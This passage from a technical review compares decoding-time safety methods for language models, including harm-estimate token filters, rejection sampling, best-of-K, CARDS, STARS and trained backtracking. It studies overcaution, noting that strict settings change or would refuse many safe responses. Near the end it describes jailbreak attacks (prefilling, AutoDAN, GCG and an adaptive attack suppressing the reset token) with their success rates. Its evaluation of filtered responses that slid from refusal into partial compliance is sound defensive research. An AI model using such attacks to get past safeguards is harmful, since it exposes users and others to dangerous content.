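4. If all 40 exceed the ceiling, keep the one with the lowest estimate.

The program then appends the token and moves to the next position, until it draws the end-of-sequence token.

The first token to pass follows the filtered distribution exactly. Each draw produces a given allowed token a with probability π(a | s) and some allowed token with probability Z, so a's share of the accepted draws is π(a | s)/Z. On average this takes 1/Z draws, or about 2.2 in the example. Repeated sampling works badly when Z is small. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 1 per cent, all 40 draws fail about two times in three. If the only safe continuation is a refusal with a probability of 1 in 10,000, 40 draws produce it about 0.4 per cent of the time, although its probability under the filtered distribution is 1.

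Robotics has close equivalents of these steps. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* redraws actions in the same way. *FAITH* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for high-dimensional systems, follows its critic's safety condition when some action can meet it and otherwise prioritizes lower harm, much like the fourth step above. According to the paper, the critic gives a practical estimate of safety, not a formal certificate.

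The extra computation for text is modest, because most first draws pass. On HH-RLHF, the program generated about 69 tokens per second at the most lenient ceiling tested and 45 at the strictest. Changing the maximum number of candidates from 40 to 10 or 80 had no visible effect on harmlessness or helpfulness. The program rarely used the fourth step, except at the strictest setting on HH-RLHF.

### When a wrong estimate crosses the ceiling

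Einbinder and colleagues argue that filtering is more robust than reweighting to errors in the estimates. An error changes the filter's output only if it moves a token across the ceiling, whereas every error affects the exponential rule. The next table shows the true expected harm under each method for several wrong estimates of token A's harm, whose true value is 0.40. The filter's ceiling is 0.30 and the exponential rule's strength is 12, so that both methods give the same expected harm when the estimate is correct.

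| Estimate for A | Filter | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (correct) | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| 0.31 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| 0.28 | 0.250 | 0.106 |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.144 |

An error of 0.09 has no effect on the filter. With an error of 0.12, the filter accepts A, which regains its full share of the probability, and expected harm triples to 0.25. Under the exponential rule, expected harm rises a little from each row to the next, but it is much lower than the filter's in the last two rows. Even if the estimator also underestimated D by 0.12 and overestimated B and C by 0.12 each, the exponential rule's expected harm would be 0.173.

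The researchers' own theorem allows for this. Suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than η. Let N be the base probability of allowed tokens within η of the ceiling, and F the base probability of forbidden tokens within η of it. The most probability that errors can shift from some tokens to others is then the larger of

N/Z and F/(Z − N + F)

In the example, F and the second expression are both zero for errors below 0.10, because no token's estimate is that close to 0.30. For errors up to 0.12, F is 0.50 and the second expression is 0.53. The robustness claim therefore holds when little probability lies near the ceiling. A developer can check this before choosing a ceiling by sampling next tokens at many prefixes and plotting their estimates. If the estimates cluster around a proposed ceiling, that is a reason to move it.

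A second theorem compares the average safety of the two methods when errors push every estimate towards the ceiling and possibly past it. Filtering is safer on average if the probability that the filter picks a token truly above the ceiling, plus the probability that reweighting picks one truly below it, is less than 1. In this comparison, however, the filter must keep *each* token at or below the ceiling, while reweighting only has to bring the *average* down to it. At the example prefix, the base model's average harm of 0.2825 already meets a ceiling of 0.30, so reweighting under this definition would do nothing.

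This difference accounts for most of the filter's lead over reweighting in the researchers' simulations. In one, 50 equally likely tokens have harm values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the ceiling is 0.35. With exact estimates, expected harm is about 0.17 for the filter and, by construction, 0.35 for reweighting. Their results imply that errors of 0.20 raise these figures to about 0.27 and 0.38. The filter is still safer, but the errors increase its expected harm about three times as much as they increase reweighting's. In another simulation, most of the probability lies near the ceiling. With errors of only 0.05, 58 per cent of the tokens the filter picks truly exceed the ceiling, and errors of 0.10 raise that to 86 per cent.

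The intermediate noise levels in the added-noise experiment support a similar interpretation. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the second-highest level lowered the filter's share of harmless responses from 0.935 to 0.850. On BeaverTails, the filter scored 0.890 at the same level and Controlled Decoding scored 0.900, the filter's only loss in 15 comparisons. Noise never lowered Controlled Decoding's share by more than 2.5 points on any dataset, though at its weak setting the method had little improvement to lose.

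A trained estimator's errors are also worse than random noise because they tend to affect whole classes of text at once. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested small networks that classify a request as safe or unsafe from a language model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. They caught most plainly worded harmful requests but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreak templates, which are standard wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also flagged harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, so a stricter cut-off would have caught some of the missed requests but flagged more harmless prompts. If a harm estimator misses harmful text in a similar way, its estimates may be too low for all 40 candidates, and drawing more won't help.

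In robotics, a critic trained on the movements of a cautious safety policy gets few examples of the task-directed movements it must later judge, as *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out. Srinivasan and colleagues left such unfamiliar inputs to future work. Unfamiliar inputs are less of a problem for text filters at the start of a response, because the base model that proposes the candidate tokens also wrote the critic's training responses.

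### Results on three datasets

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS. CARDS is a softer form of rejection. In the version they used, a candidate whose safety value is 0.1 below a moving threshold still has a 37 per cent chance of acceptance, and one 0.3 below has a 5 per cent chance.

To set the harm ceiling, the researchers chose the share of safe responses that the filter was allowed to change, then used held-out safe responses to find the strictest ceiling within that limit. The table shows results with up to 40 candidates per token.

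| Allowed false interventions | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF | Unchanged, HH-RLHF | Harmless, BeaverTails | Helpful, BeaverTails | Unchanged, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.84 | | 1.00 | 0.86 | | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.830 | 0.500 | 0.83 | 0.865 | 0.570 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.895 | 0.475 | 0.64 | 0.855 | 0.555 | 0.69 |
| 0.45 | 0.935 | 0.450 | 0.44 | 0.900 | 0.560 | 0.48 |
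| 0.65 | 0.960 | 0.430 | 0.31 | 0.925 | 0.510 | 0.31 |
| 0.85 | 0.960 | 0.420 | 0.13 | 0.950 | 0.470 | 0.15 |

Standard errors are about 0.02 for harmlessness and 0.035 for helpfulness. On HH-RLHF, the gain at an allowance of 0.45 is about three standard errors. On BeaverTails, the gain at the same allowance could be due to chance, and only the two strictest settings give a clear improvement.

At an allowance of 0.05, the filter made no measurable difference to safety on either dataset, even though it changed 17 per cent of the HH-RLHF responses. Safe responses can account for only about 4 points of that, so the other 13 points must be responses that would have been harmful without the filter. Since 16 per cent of responses were harmful to begin with, the filter seems to have changed roughly three quarters of the harmful ones or more, yet about as many responses were harmful at the end. The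 BeaverTails results are similar.

A likely explanation is that a small allowance forces a high ceiling, so the filter acts only once harm is probable and accepts replacements whose predicted harm is only slightly below the ceiling. In the four-token example, a ceiling of 0.85 forbids D but still allows A, and expected harm falls only to 0.25. Similarly, in most Recovery RL violations in simulation, the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed. Developers who filter text should therefore count both how many harmful responses the filter changed and how many it made safe.

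The stricter settings reduce harmful responses, but they also change many safe ones. At an allowance of 0.45 on HH-RLHF, the filter changed about 56 of every 100 responses. At most 16 of those were harmful, so at least about 40 were safe. The net reduction was nine or ten harmful responses per 100. Measured helpfulness fell by several points over the range of settings.

The filter stayed closest to the base model's text on all three datasets, even on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had no advantage in helpfulness. On unsafe outputs alone, it did about as well as its competitors, so its advantage comes from leaving more of the safe responses unchanged.

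### Safe responses that became harmful

A false intervention can make a safe response harmful, as well as spoil its style, because the system draws a new continuation after the filter rejects a token. At the example prefix with a ceiling of 0.30, the filter changes 5,500 of every 10,000 responses. Without the filter, 2,450 of these would have been harmful and 3,050 safe. After the change, 8.3 per cent of each group are harmful, so the filter makes 2,246 harmful responses safe and 254 safe responses harmful.

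Einbinder and colleagues publish three real cases. In one, a user asked how to make a Molotov cocktail. The base model refused and suggested learning about the history of the term. The filtered output matched this refusal word for word until near the end, where the filter apparently rejected the harmless word "other". The model then finished the refusal with a different continuation, claimed an educational purpose, and began to describe the device. The same thing happened with a request about making a pipe for crack cocaine, at an allowance of only 0.05.

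In the third case, the user asked how to manipulate people emotionally. Both versions condemned manipulation, but the filtered one also listed tactics with examples to help readers recognise them. The judge labelled the filtered version unsafe, though some readers would disagree.

In all three cases, the filtered response disclaimed the request and then partly fulfilled it. An estimator that treats a disclaimer as a sign of safety would predict little harm just as such a response begins to comply. Three examples can't show that this weakness is common. A developer could find out by reporting how many responses changed from safe to harmful separately from how many changed from harmful to safe, since the overall rate combines them.

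### One model for the labels and the verdicts

The weakest part of the evaluation is that the small Llama model that produced the estimator's training labels also made the final judgments of harm and, with different instructions, of helpfulness. It was also one of the three base models, so in some runs the same model wrote the responses, labelled them and graded the result.

Part of the filter's score may therefore come from avoiding harmless text that the judge wrongly flags. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 examples, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. Allowing for sampling error, they would probably agree with it on 88 to 95 per cent of similar examples, so the labels broadly match the researchers' idea of harm. But people who had no part in writing the judge's instructions might have agreed with it less.

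The agreement figure also doesn't show how well the judge grades filtered text. If the judge wrongly flagged 8.6 per cent of safe responses of every kind, no system could bring the measured rate of harm below 8.6 per cent, yet the filter brought it down to 4 per cent on HH-RLHF. One explanation is that the judge wrongly flags fewer safe responses than that, and most of the 24 disagreements were harmful responses that it missed. If half of the sample was harmful, it could have missed up to 17 per cent of the harmful responses. The other explanation is that the filter learned to avoid safe responses that the judge wrongly flags, in which case part of the measured improvement isn't a real reduction in harm.

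People could settle the matter by labelling filtered and unfiltered responses to the same prompts without knowing which is which. A few hundred prompts would be enough to detect a gain of nine or ten points. Using a second model as the judge would be cheaper, but models trained on similar data may miss the same problems.

### Later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments as of early October 2026. The closest thing to a replication is from the method's developers, who released a trained estimator for Mistral-7B. Its model card, *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, gives results for 2,178 held-out HH-RLHF prompts. With a ceiling of 0.30 and up to 8 candidates per token, the share of harmful responses fell from 46.2 to 35.9 per cent. The average helpfulness score, from a separate reward model, also fell, from 0.532 to 0.466.

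With this many prompts, the reduction in harm is far too large to be chance. But the verdicts came from a Llama-3.1-8B judge, and more than a third of the responses were still harmful. That rate is higher than the ceiling, so either some estimates were too low or the program often found no acceptable candidate among its eight. The base model's rate of 46.2 per cent is nearly three times the 16 per cent in the paper, which shows how much such results depend on which prompts are used and how the responses are judged.

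The card recommends 0.30 because higher ceilings did little to reduce harm. A ceiling of about 0.80, chosen to limit false interventions, left the rate of harm almost unchanged, and some ceilings of 0.70 or more gave slightly worse results than no steering. These findings agree with the paper's results at an allowance of 0.05.

According to the card, the hidden states Mistral produces while writing one token at a time differ slightly from those it produces when reading a finished response in one pass (their cosine similarity is about 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). An estimator trained on hidden states from finished responses can therefore have a good ROC-AUC on stored responses and still fail to steer generation. To avoid this, the developers recorded the hidden states for training while the model was writing.

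In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group's Sing Team tested a related filter with a separate judge. The filter uses a small network that reads the hidden states of the team's Ling-3.0-flash model and scores the text as the model writes it. The team took 500 prompts with openings that annotators had marked safe, and sampled eight continuations from each. The score predicted harm that had not yet appeared in the text. About 2 per cent of continuations turned out harmful where the score was lowest, compared with 43 per cent where it was highest.

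They then simulated a filter on 16 openings that could lead to either harmful or harmless text. They sampled 24 passages of 64 tokens from each opening, scored them for predicted harm, and removed those with the highest scores. Before filtering, about 76 per cent of the continuations were harmful. Removing half of the passages lowered this to 53 per cent, which was as good as removing the half with the worst measured outcomes. Removing 90 per cent lowered it to about 22 per cent, whereas the best possible selection would have lowered it to almost zero.

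The result at the halfway point is weaker evidence that the network can predict harm than it seems. For the rate to fall from 76 to 53 per cent, about 99 per cent of the continuations from the removed half must have been harmful. Many of those passages had probably become openly harmful within their 64 tokens, so the network could detect the harm without predicting it. Its ranking was weaker among the remaining passages, where the outcome was less certain. A token filter deals mostly with such uncertain cases, because it has to decide before the harmful text exists.

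## Resampling blocks and whole responses

A system can avoid judging tokens so early by letting the base model write a longer passage, or the whole response, and judging the result. In the running example, a filter with a ceiling of 0.30 rejects token A every time, although six in ten of its continuations are safe. A system that waited until each continuation had clearly turned safe or harmful could keep the safe ones, but each rejection would waste more text.

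### Redrawing until a classifier accepts

The simplest procedure is to generate a full response with the base model, run a classifier on it, and resample from the prompt if the classifier rejects it. This requires only an ordinary classifier of finished responses, with no estimates for unfinished text. With a perfect classifier, the accepted responses would have the same distribution as responses sampled using the Bayes rule with exact values.

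Real classifiers do make mistakes. Let h be the prompt's rate of harm, m the share of harmful responses that the classifier misses, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. A draw is harmful and accepted with probability h·m, and safe and accepted with probability (1 − h)(1 − f). After any other result the system draws again, so the share of accepted responses that are harmful is

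h·m / [h·m + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

Suppose a classifier misses 20 per cent of harmful responses (m = 0.2) and flags 2 per cent of safe ones (f = 0.02). Redrawing flagged responses cuts the harmful share from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent on an ordinary prompt, but only from 80 per cent to about 45 per cent on a prompt where most of the base model's responses are harmful. The odds of harm are multiplied by m/(1 − f), or about one fifth, on both prompts, so the second prompt's odds of 4 to 1 become nearly even.

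More redraws don't help, because each new draw has the same chance of being harmful and still being accepted. If the system would otherwise refuse, they make the user more likely to receive a harmful response. The table shows what the user receives on the 80 per cent prompt when the system refuses after a set number of rejections.

| Attempts before refusing | Harmful response | Safe response | Refusal |
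|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20% | 64% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 41% |
| 5 | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| No limit | 45% | 55% | 0% |

Each extra attempt adds safe and harmful responses in the same ratio, about 1.2 to 1. If one harmful response does more damage than 1.2 safe ones do good, it is best not to attempt this prompt at all.

The system doesn't know which kind of prompt it has, but each rejection makes the dangerous kind more likely. Suppose one prompt in 20 is of the 80 per cent kind and the rest are ordinary. Dangerous prompts then make up 36 per cent of second attempts and 86 per cent of third attempts. The classifier rejects only 6 per cent of responses to ordinary prompts, so a developer who allows one or two redraws gets most of the benefit on those prompts.

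*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same limit in programming. The researchers had language models write programs until one passed the basic tests of a coding benchmark, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often, so some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and sometimes zero, even with free computation. The evidence comes from code, but the same arithmetic applies to harm, because a wrong program that passes the basic tests corresponds to a harmful response that the filter misses.

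The calculation also assumes that the classifier misses the same share of harmful responses on every prompt, but attackers look for prompts on which it misses more. If it missed 60 per cent of the harmful responses to the dangerous prompt, 71 per cent of the accepted responses would be harmful.

### Best-of-K and its divergence

Best-of-K draws a fixed number K of complete responses and returns the one with the lowest harm estimate, so the developer knows the amount of computation in advance. If each response is harmful with probability h and the ranking is perfect, the returned response is harmful only when all K are, which has probability h^K. For a prompt with h = 0.8 and K = 16, that is 2.8 per cent.

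A simple formula limits how far best-of-K moves from the base model. Rank every response that the base model could write by its harm estimate, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of K draws has rank u with density K·u^(K−1), since any of the K draws can win and the other K − 1 must rank below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density. For the winner, the average of ln u is −1/K, so

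KL = ln K + (K − 1) · E[ln u] = ln K − (K − 1)/K

The formula gives 0.64 nats at K = 4, about 1.84 at K = 16 and 3.17 at K = 64. Its derivation treats ranks as continuous, but a language model's responses are discrete and several may tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. The bound can be far higher than the actual divergence. If an error-free scorer outputs only "safe" or "harmful" and the system breaks ties at random, best-of-16 from the example prefix nearly always returns a random safe continuation. The divergence is then 0.33 nats, less than a fifth of the bound.

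### Choosing between blocks

Best-of-K generates every response to the end, which wastes computation on those that go wrong in the first sentence. Blockwise Controlled Decoding, from Mudgal and colleagues, selects among partial responses instead. The base model writes K continuations of M tokens each from the current prefix, the estimator scores each extended prefix, and the system keeps the block with the best score. It repeats this until it keeps a block that ends the response.

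Recovery RL's planning policy also looks several steps ahead. A robot that plans this way usually carries out only the first movement before planning again, because its model may be wrong about what happens next. A text system doesn't have this problem, so it can keep the whole block.

For the same K, blockwise selection generates about as many tokens as best-of-K, but the user waits for one block of M tokens, rather than a full response, before seeing any output. It may also need a smaller K. With response length as the reward, six candidates per block gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50, and Mudgal and colleagues report that blockwise selection can use up to ten times fewer samples. Selecting among six blocks at three points covers 216 combinations, although the base model generates only 18 blocks.

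That reduction in candidates may not carry over to harm, since the researchers used length as the reward. They chose it because it is free of noise and a system can't over-optimise it. For helpful and harmless dialogue and for summaries, blockwise selection did not match best-of-K. But when they applied blockwise selection to a model already trained on preferences, it needed 8 candidates instead of 32 for a similar result.

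The divergence bound also applies to each block separately, so it adds up over a response. At K = 16, the bound is 1.84 nats per block, or about 18 nats for a 300-token response with ten blocks of up to 32 tokens. Mudgal and colleagues report overfitting above 10 nats. The true divergence may be much lower than the bound, but a developer can't assume it stays within the 1.84 nats that apply to best-of-16 on whole responses.

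### Segment-level rejection in CARDS and STARS

CARDS and STARS also work in blocks, but they redraw one block at a time until one passes, so they stop early when the first candidate is good enough. They use the same acceptance rule. If r is the reward model's score for the prefix with the new block, and τ is the current threshold, the system accepts the block with probability

min(1, e^((r − τ)/β))

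A block at or above the threshold always passes. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses β = 0.7 for CARDS, so a block 0.7 below the threshold passes 37 per cent of the time.

CARDS raises its threshold linearly towards a target score during generation, because longer prefixes tend to get higher rewards. The threshold starts halfway between the prompt's score and the target. If the prompt scores 5 and the target is 8.5, the threshold is 6.75 at the start and 7.63 halfway through.

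The methods differ in where they end a block. CARDS ends a block before the token where the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities reaches a set level, or after about 32 tokens if that comes first. High entropy means the model's prediction is uncertain, which tends to happen where a new phrase or idea begins. Li and colleagues found that a reward model trained on complete responses was more accurate on these blocks than on blocks of fixed length.

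*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) cuts the response every 32 tokens. It wrote responses of up to 128 tokens in four blocks, trying at most 20 candidates per block before accepting the next one whatever its score. The ICML 2026 version gives two reasons for fixed blocks. A model can be confident while making an error, so CARDS may not cut at the error, and blocks of different lengths waste hardware when a server handles many responses together. The 32-token limit in CARDS weakens the first reason, because CARDS eventually checks even a confident passage. Li and colleagues' own results support the second. When they processed four responses at once and cut them all at the same points, the reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74 and the number of base-model calls per response rose from 568 to 927.

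CARDS needs much less computation than methods that score whole responses or single tokens. The table shows the average number of model calls per response and the time taken to generate 100 responses, using Llama-7B on HH-RLHF.

| Method | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| Whole-response rejection | 2,554 | 20 | 224.3 |
| ARGS (scores each token) | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
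| TreeBoN (best-of-K with a tree of blocks) | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

CARDS took about a third as long as best-of-20, but only a fifth less time than TreeBoN. It still made more than six times as many base-model calls as the 128 needed for an unsteered response of the same length.

STARS did not show a similar saving in its first version. The researchers compared it with best-of-10 because that used about the same computation. The two performed about equally, with STARS having the higher win rate in six of 12 comparisons across six models and two sets of prompts about harm. However, its cap limits the worst case to roughly the 2,560 tokens that best-of-20 always generates.

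### How much harm they prevented

CARDS's safety results are much weaker than its speed results. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from SafeRLHF. The table gives the share of requests that elicited harmful text.

| Base model | Prompts | No steering | Best-of-20 | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | AdvBench | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama-7B | SafeRLHF | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
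| Mistral-7B | AdvBench | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

CARDS had the lowest rate of these methods in every row, but most requests still succeeded. This is probably partly because rejection can't find many safe responses if the base model almost never writes one. The reward models also reflect general preferences, so they may give a high score to a detailed answer to a harmful request. When CARDS used a harm estimator instead of a reward model, it still changed more responses than the token filter proposed by Einbinder and colleagues.

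On prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful responses, STARS won 93 to 97 per cent of comparisons for four base models and about 86 per cent for two fine-tuned ones. Best-of-10 scored higher for four of the six models. These win rates are weak evidence of how often the output was harmful, because GPT-4.1 had to pick the less harmful of two responses, with no ties allowed, and a harmful response could still win. The judge also ignored accuracy. One published STARS response, to a question about picking locks to steal, claims that every known method leaves evidence of tampering.

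### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Like reweighting, picking the lowest of several harm estimates favours candidates whose harm is underestimated. Suppose that 16 candidates all have a true harm of 0.20, and that the estimator makes independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of 16 such errors averages −1.77 standard deviations, so the selected candidate's estimate averages about 0.02, although its true harm is 0.20. With four candidates, it would average about 0.10.

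If the candidates really do differ, selection achieves something, but less than the estimates suggest. Let s be the standard deviation of true harm among the candidates and σ that of the errors. When both are normally distributed, the real share of the apparent improvement is

s² / (s² + σ²)

When s is 0.05 and σ is 0.10, only a fifth of the apparent reduction in harm is real. The candidate with the lowest estimated harm out of 16 then has an average estimate of about 0.00 and an average true harm of 0.16.

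Redrawing until a candidate passes has the same bias. In the example where every candidate has a true harm of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.10 on the estimate accepts about one in six. The accepted candidates have an average estimate of 0.05, but their true harm is still 0.20.

Researchers call this problem over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they increased K in best-of-K, the small model's score for the chosen response kept rising, but the gold score eventually levelled off and could fall. They fitted the gold score with d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which extra candidates lower the gold score.

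On Mistral-7B, CARDS raised the average score from the reward model that guided it from 5.05 to 12.49. The score from a second reward model, trained for Llama-7B and using a different scale, barely changed, rising from 6.05 to 6.14. In a test on Llama-7B with the reward models' roles reversed, the score from the one not guiding generation rose from 1.58 to 3.89, so some of the gain there was shared. Selection can also favour harmless-looking features unrelated to safety. When Mudgal and colleagues selected blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness, the responses became longer. A length penalty corrected this but lowered the win rate.

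One remedy is to use fewer candidates and choose K using a judge that was not used for selection. Better estimators also help. Gao and colleagues found less over-optimisation with larger reward models and more training data. Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines several estimators. Averaging four with independent errors would halve σ in the example and raise the winner's estimate from 0.02 to 0.11. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would rise only to 0.06. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it, because their members shared some errors.

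A developer can also measure the bias directly by running the selection and then sampling repeated continuations of the winning prefixes. Ordinary calibration tests don't detect this bias because they cover all prefixes, not just the winners. A correction fitted to the winners makes the reported risk accurate only for the value of K used in the fitting, and it doesn't make the winners safer.

### Choosing a block length

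Short blocks reach the user sooner. At 50 tokens per second, a 32-token block takes about 0.6 seconds and a 300-token response takes six seconds. Generating candidates in parallel adds little delay if the hardware has spare capacity, but each redraw after a rejection adds the time it takes to generate another block.

Resampling short blocks also wastes fewer tokens. Suppose that each of ten 32-token blocks passes with probability 0.7, and that a full response passes only if all ten do. Resampling blocks separately requires about 460 tokens on average, while resampling full responses requires about 11,300. However, the blockwise system can get stuck after accepting a bad block unless it can return to an earlier prefix.

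Errors in the estimates are a reason to use longer blocks. Under the base model, the variance of the harm value can only grow as more text is generated. From the example prefix, its standard deviation is 0.21 after one token and 0.45 by the end of the response. Most single tokens change the harm value far less than the one after this prefix, so choosing among very short blocks mostly selects for estimation errors. This may be why Mudgal and colleagues got worse results from smaller blocks. They tested no blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-K would disappear with longer ones.

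Where a block ends also matters. When Li and colleagues cut at full stops instead of at uncertain tokens, the average rating from GPT-4 rose slightly, from 7.66 to 7.80 out of 10, but base-model calls increased by 55 per cent. For text that users see as the model writes it, one sentence or about 32 tokens is a reasonable block length to start with. For short replies and work that nobody is waiting for, the system can judge whole responses, which lets it use a classifier trained on finished text. A developer can choose between block lengths by measuring how much the true harm varies between candidates from the same prefix at each length, and comparing that variation with the estimator's error.

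## Recovering or stopping when no acceptable continuation is found

A filter or block sampler sometimes reaches its sampling limit with every candidate above the harm ceiling, and it then needs a fallback. In Recovery RL, the recovery policy takes over as soon as the critic rejects an action, but a text system has several options.

| Fallback | Main cost | Counterpart in Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|
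| Keep the least harmful candidate | The harm ceiling no longer holds | A recovery policy that minimises the critic's estimate for the next action |
| Return to an earlier prefix | Wasted text and delay | None, because a robot can't undo a movement |
| Hand over to a safer model | A second model, which must read the whole text | The separate recovery policy |
| Insert a refusal | The user may lose a safe answer | None, though other robots switch to a hand-designed safety controller |
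| End the response | An unfinished answer | None |

### How often every candidate fails

When no candidate is acceptable, Einbinder and colleagues keep the one with the lowest harm estimate. The table shows how often this happened. Each range covers four runs, with 10, 20, 40 and 80 candidates per token.

| Allowed false interventions | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5–2.0% | 1.0–3.5% | 0–0.5% |
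| 0.25 | 0.5–2.0% | 4.0–8.0% | 3.0–3.5% |
| 0.45 | 2.5–5.0% | 4.5–5.0% | 3.5–5.5% |
| 0.65 | 6.5–9.5% | 4.5–6.5% | 2.5–5.5% |
| 0.85 | 68.0–71.5% | 6.5–9.5% | 5.0–9.5% |

The published standard errors match those of a proportion among 200 responses, so the figures are probably the share of responses with at least one fallback, not a share of tokens.

Drawing more candidates made no consistent difference, even at the strictest setting on HH-RLHF, where the failure rate stayed near 70 per cent. If the allowed tokens had a total probability of 5 per cent, 10 draws would all fail 60 per cent of the time, but 80 draws would all fail less than 2 per cent of the time. So at the prefixes where the filter failed, the estimator must have put nearly every likely token above the ceiling.

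With such a strict ceiling, use of the fallback is weak evidence that a response is harmful. In the run with 40 candidates, 68 per cent of responses used the fallback but only 4 per cent were harmful. A system that refused instead would have lost at least 64 harmless responses in every 100 to remove at most 4 harmful ones. At an allowance of 0.45, 4.5 per cent of responses used the fallback and 6.5 per cent were harmful. Refusing there would have lost at most 4.5 harmless responses in every 100 and might have removed up to two thirds of the harmful responses. Counting the judge's verdicts on fallback responses separately would show how many of them were harmful.

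### Why the least harmful candidate may not help

By the averaging property, at least one next token has a harm value no higher than the prefix's own, but the improvement may be tiny. Suppose the prefix has a harm value of 0.90 and the best token always lowers it by 0.02. Getting down to 0.30 would take 30 tokens, and the system might write the harmful passage in the meantime. If the estimator's errors are larger than 0.02, the system will mostly be choosing tokens whose harm it underestimates. If the text already contains something that the judge always labels harmful, every candidate has a harm value of 1, so no choice of token can lower it.

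Choosing the token with the lowest harm value can also make a safe response harder to reach. Suppose that token X has a harm value of 0.88, and so does every token that could follow it. Token Y has a harm value of 0.90, but each token sampled from the base model after Y has a one in ten chance of leading to a certainly safe response, and otherwise leads to certain harm. The fallback rule picks X, and the harm value stays at 0.88. A system that looked two tokens ahead would pick Y, draw 40 candidates for the next token and find a safe one 98.5 per cent of the time. Recovery RL's planning policy looks ahead in this way.

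### Returning to an earlier prefix

A text system can delete what it has just written and try again from an earlier point. It must save the harm estimates as it writes so that it can return to a prefix where the estimate was still low. Most language models keep separate cached results for each token, so the system can discard the later ones and reuse the rest. Models with recurrent layers, which compress the text so far into a fixed-size state, need a saved copy of that state at each possible return point.

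Going back a short distance can take more tokens than restarting from the prompt. Suppose the base model refuses a dangerous prompt 20 per cent of the time and otherwise begins to comply, and 95 per cent of continuations are harmful once it has begun. Returning to the end of the first compliant sentence gives each attempt a 5 per cent chance of success, so it takes 20 attempts on average. Returning to the prompt gives each attempt a 24 per cent chance, so it takes about four. If each attempt from the prompt takes 100 tokens and each attempt from the later point takes 50, restarting takes about 420 tokens on average instead of 1,000. A developer who doesn't know where the response went wrong can make the system go back further after each failure.

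The number of returns also needs a limit. Wang and colleagues' robots could get stuck at the edge of the danger zone even after training, and a fixed base model may keep generating the continuation the system just deleted. Forbidding the first token of that continuation helps only if the base model can't express the same thing in other words.

### Models trained to discard their own text

Some researchers train the language model itself to backtrack, which changes its weights. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the program shows the user only the part of the response that follows it. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

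Training had two stages and used pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. In supervised training, the model saw an unsafe opening and learned to continue with the reset token and the safe response. The researchers left the unsafe opening out of the training loss so that the model wouldn't learn to write it. In preference training, the model learned to prefer resetting after an unsafe opening over completing the unsafe response, and to prefer giving a safe response without a reset over abandoning it for an unsafe one.

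Supervised training alone had little effect, because the models rarely used the reset token. After preference training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 1.5 per cent of 1,033 dangerous prompts, compared with 5.2 per cent for the same model trained without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 6.1 per cent with resets and 10.8 per cent without. Scores on a general test of helpfulness rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma. One weakness is that the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the training examples and judged the results.

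The trained Llama model reset in half of its responses to these prompts, although the ordinary version wrote harmful text in only about 5 per cent. If the trained model's first drafts were harmful no more often than the ordinary version's responses, about nine in ten resets were unnecessary. But the drafts may have been harmful more often, because the preference training favours some harmful openings as long as a reset follows. Outside the safety tests, the models almost never reset.

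Zhang and colleagues also tried four attacks. Prefilling starts the response with words of agreement, AutoDAN rewrites human-written jailbreak prompts, and GCG searches for a string to add to the prompt. The adaptive attack extends GCG by also lowering the probability of the reset token at every position. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Attack | Success without resets | Success with resets | Responses with a reset |
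|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

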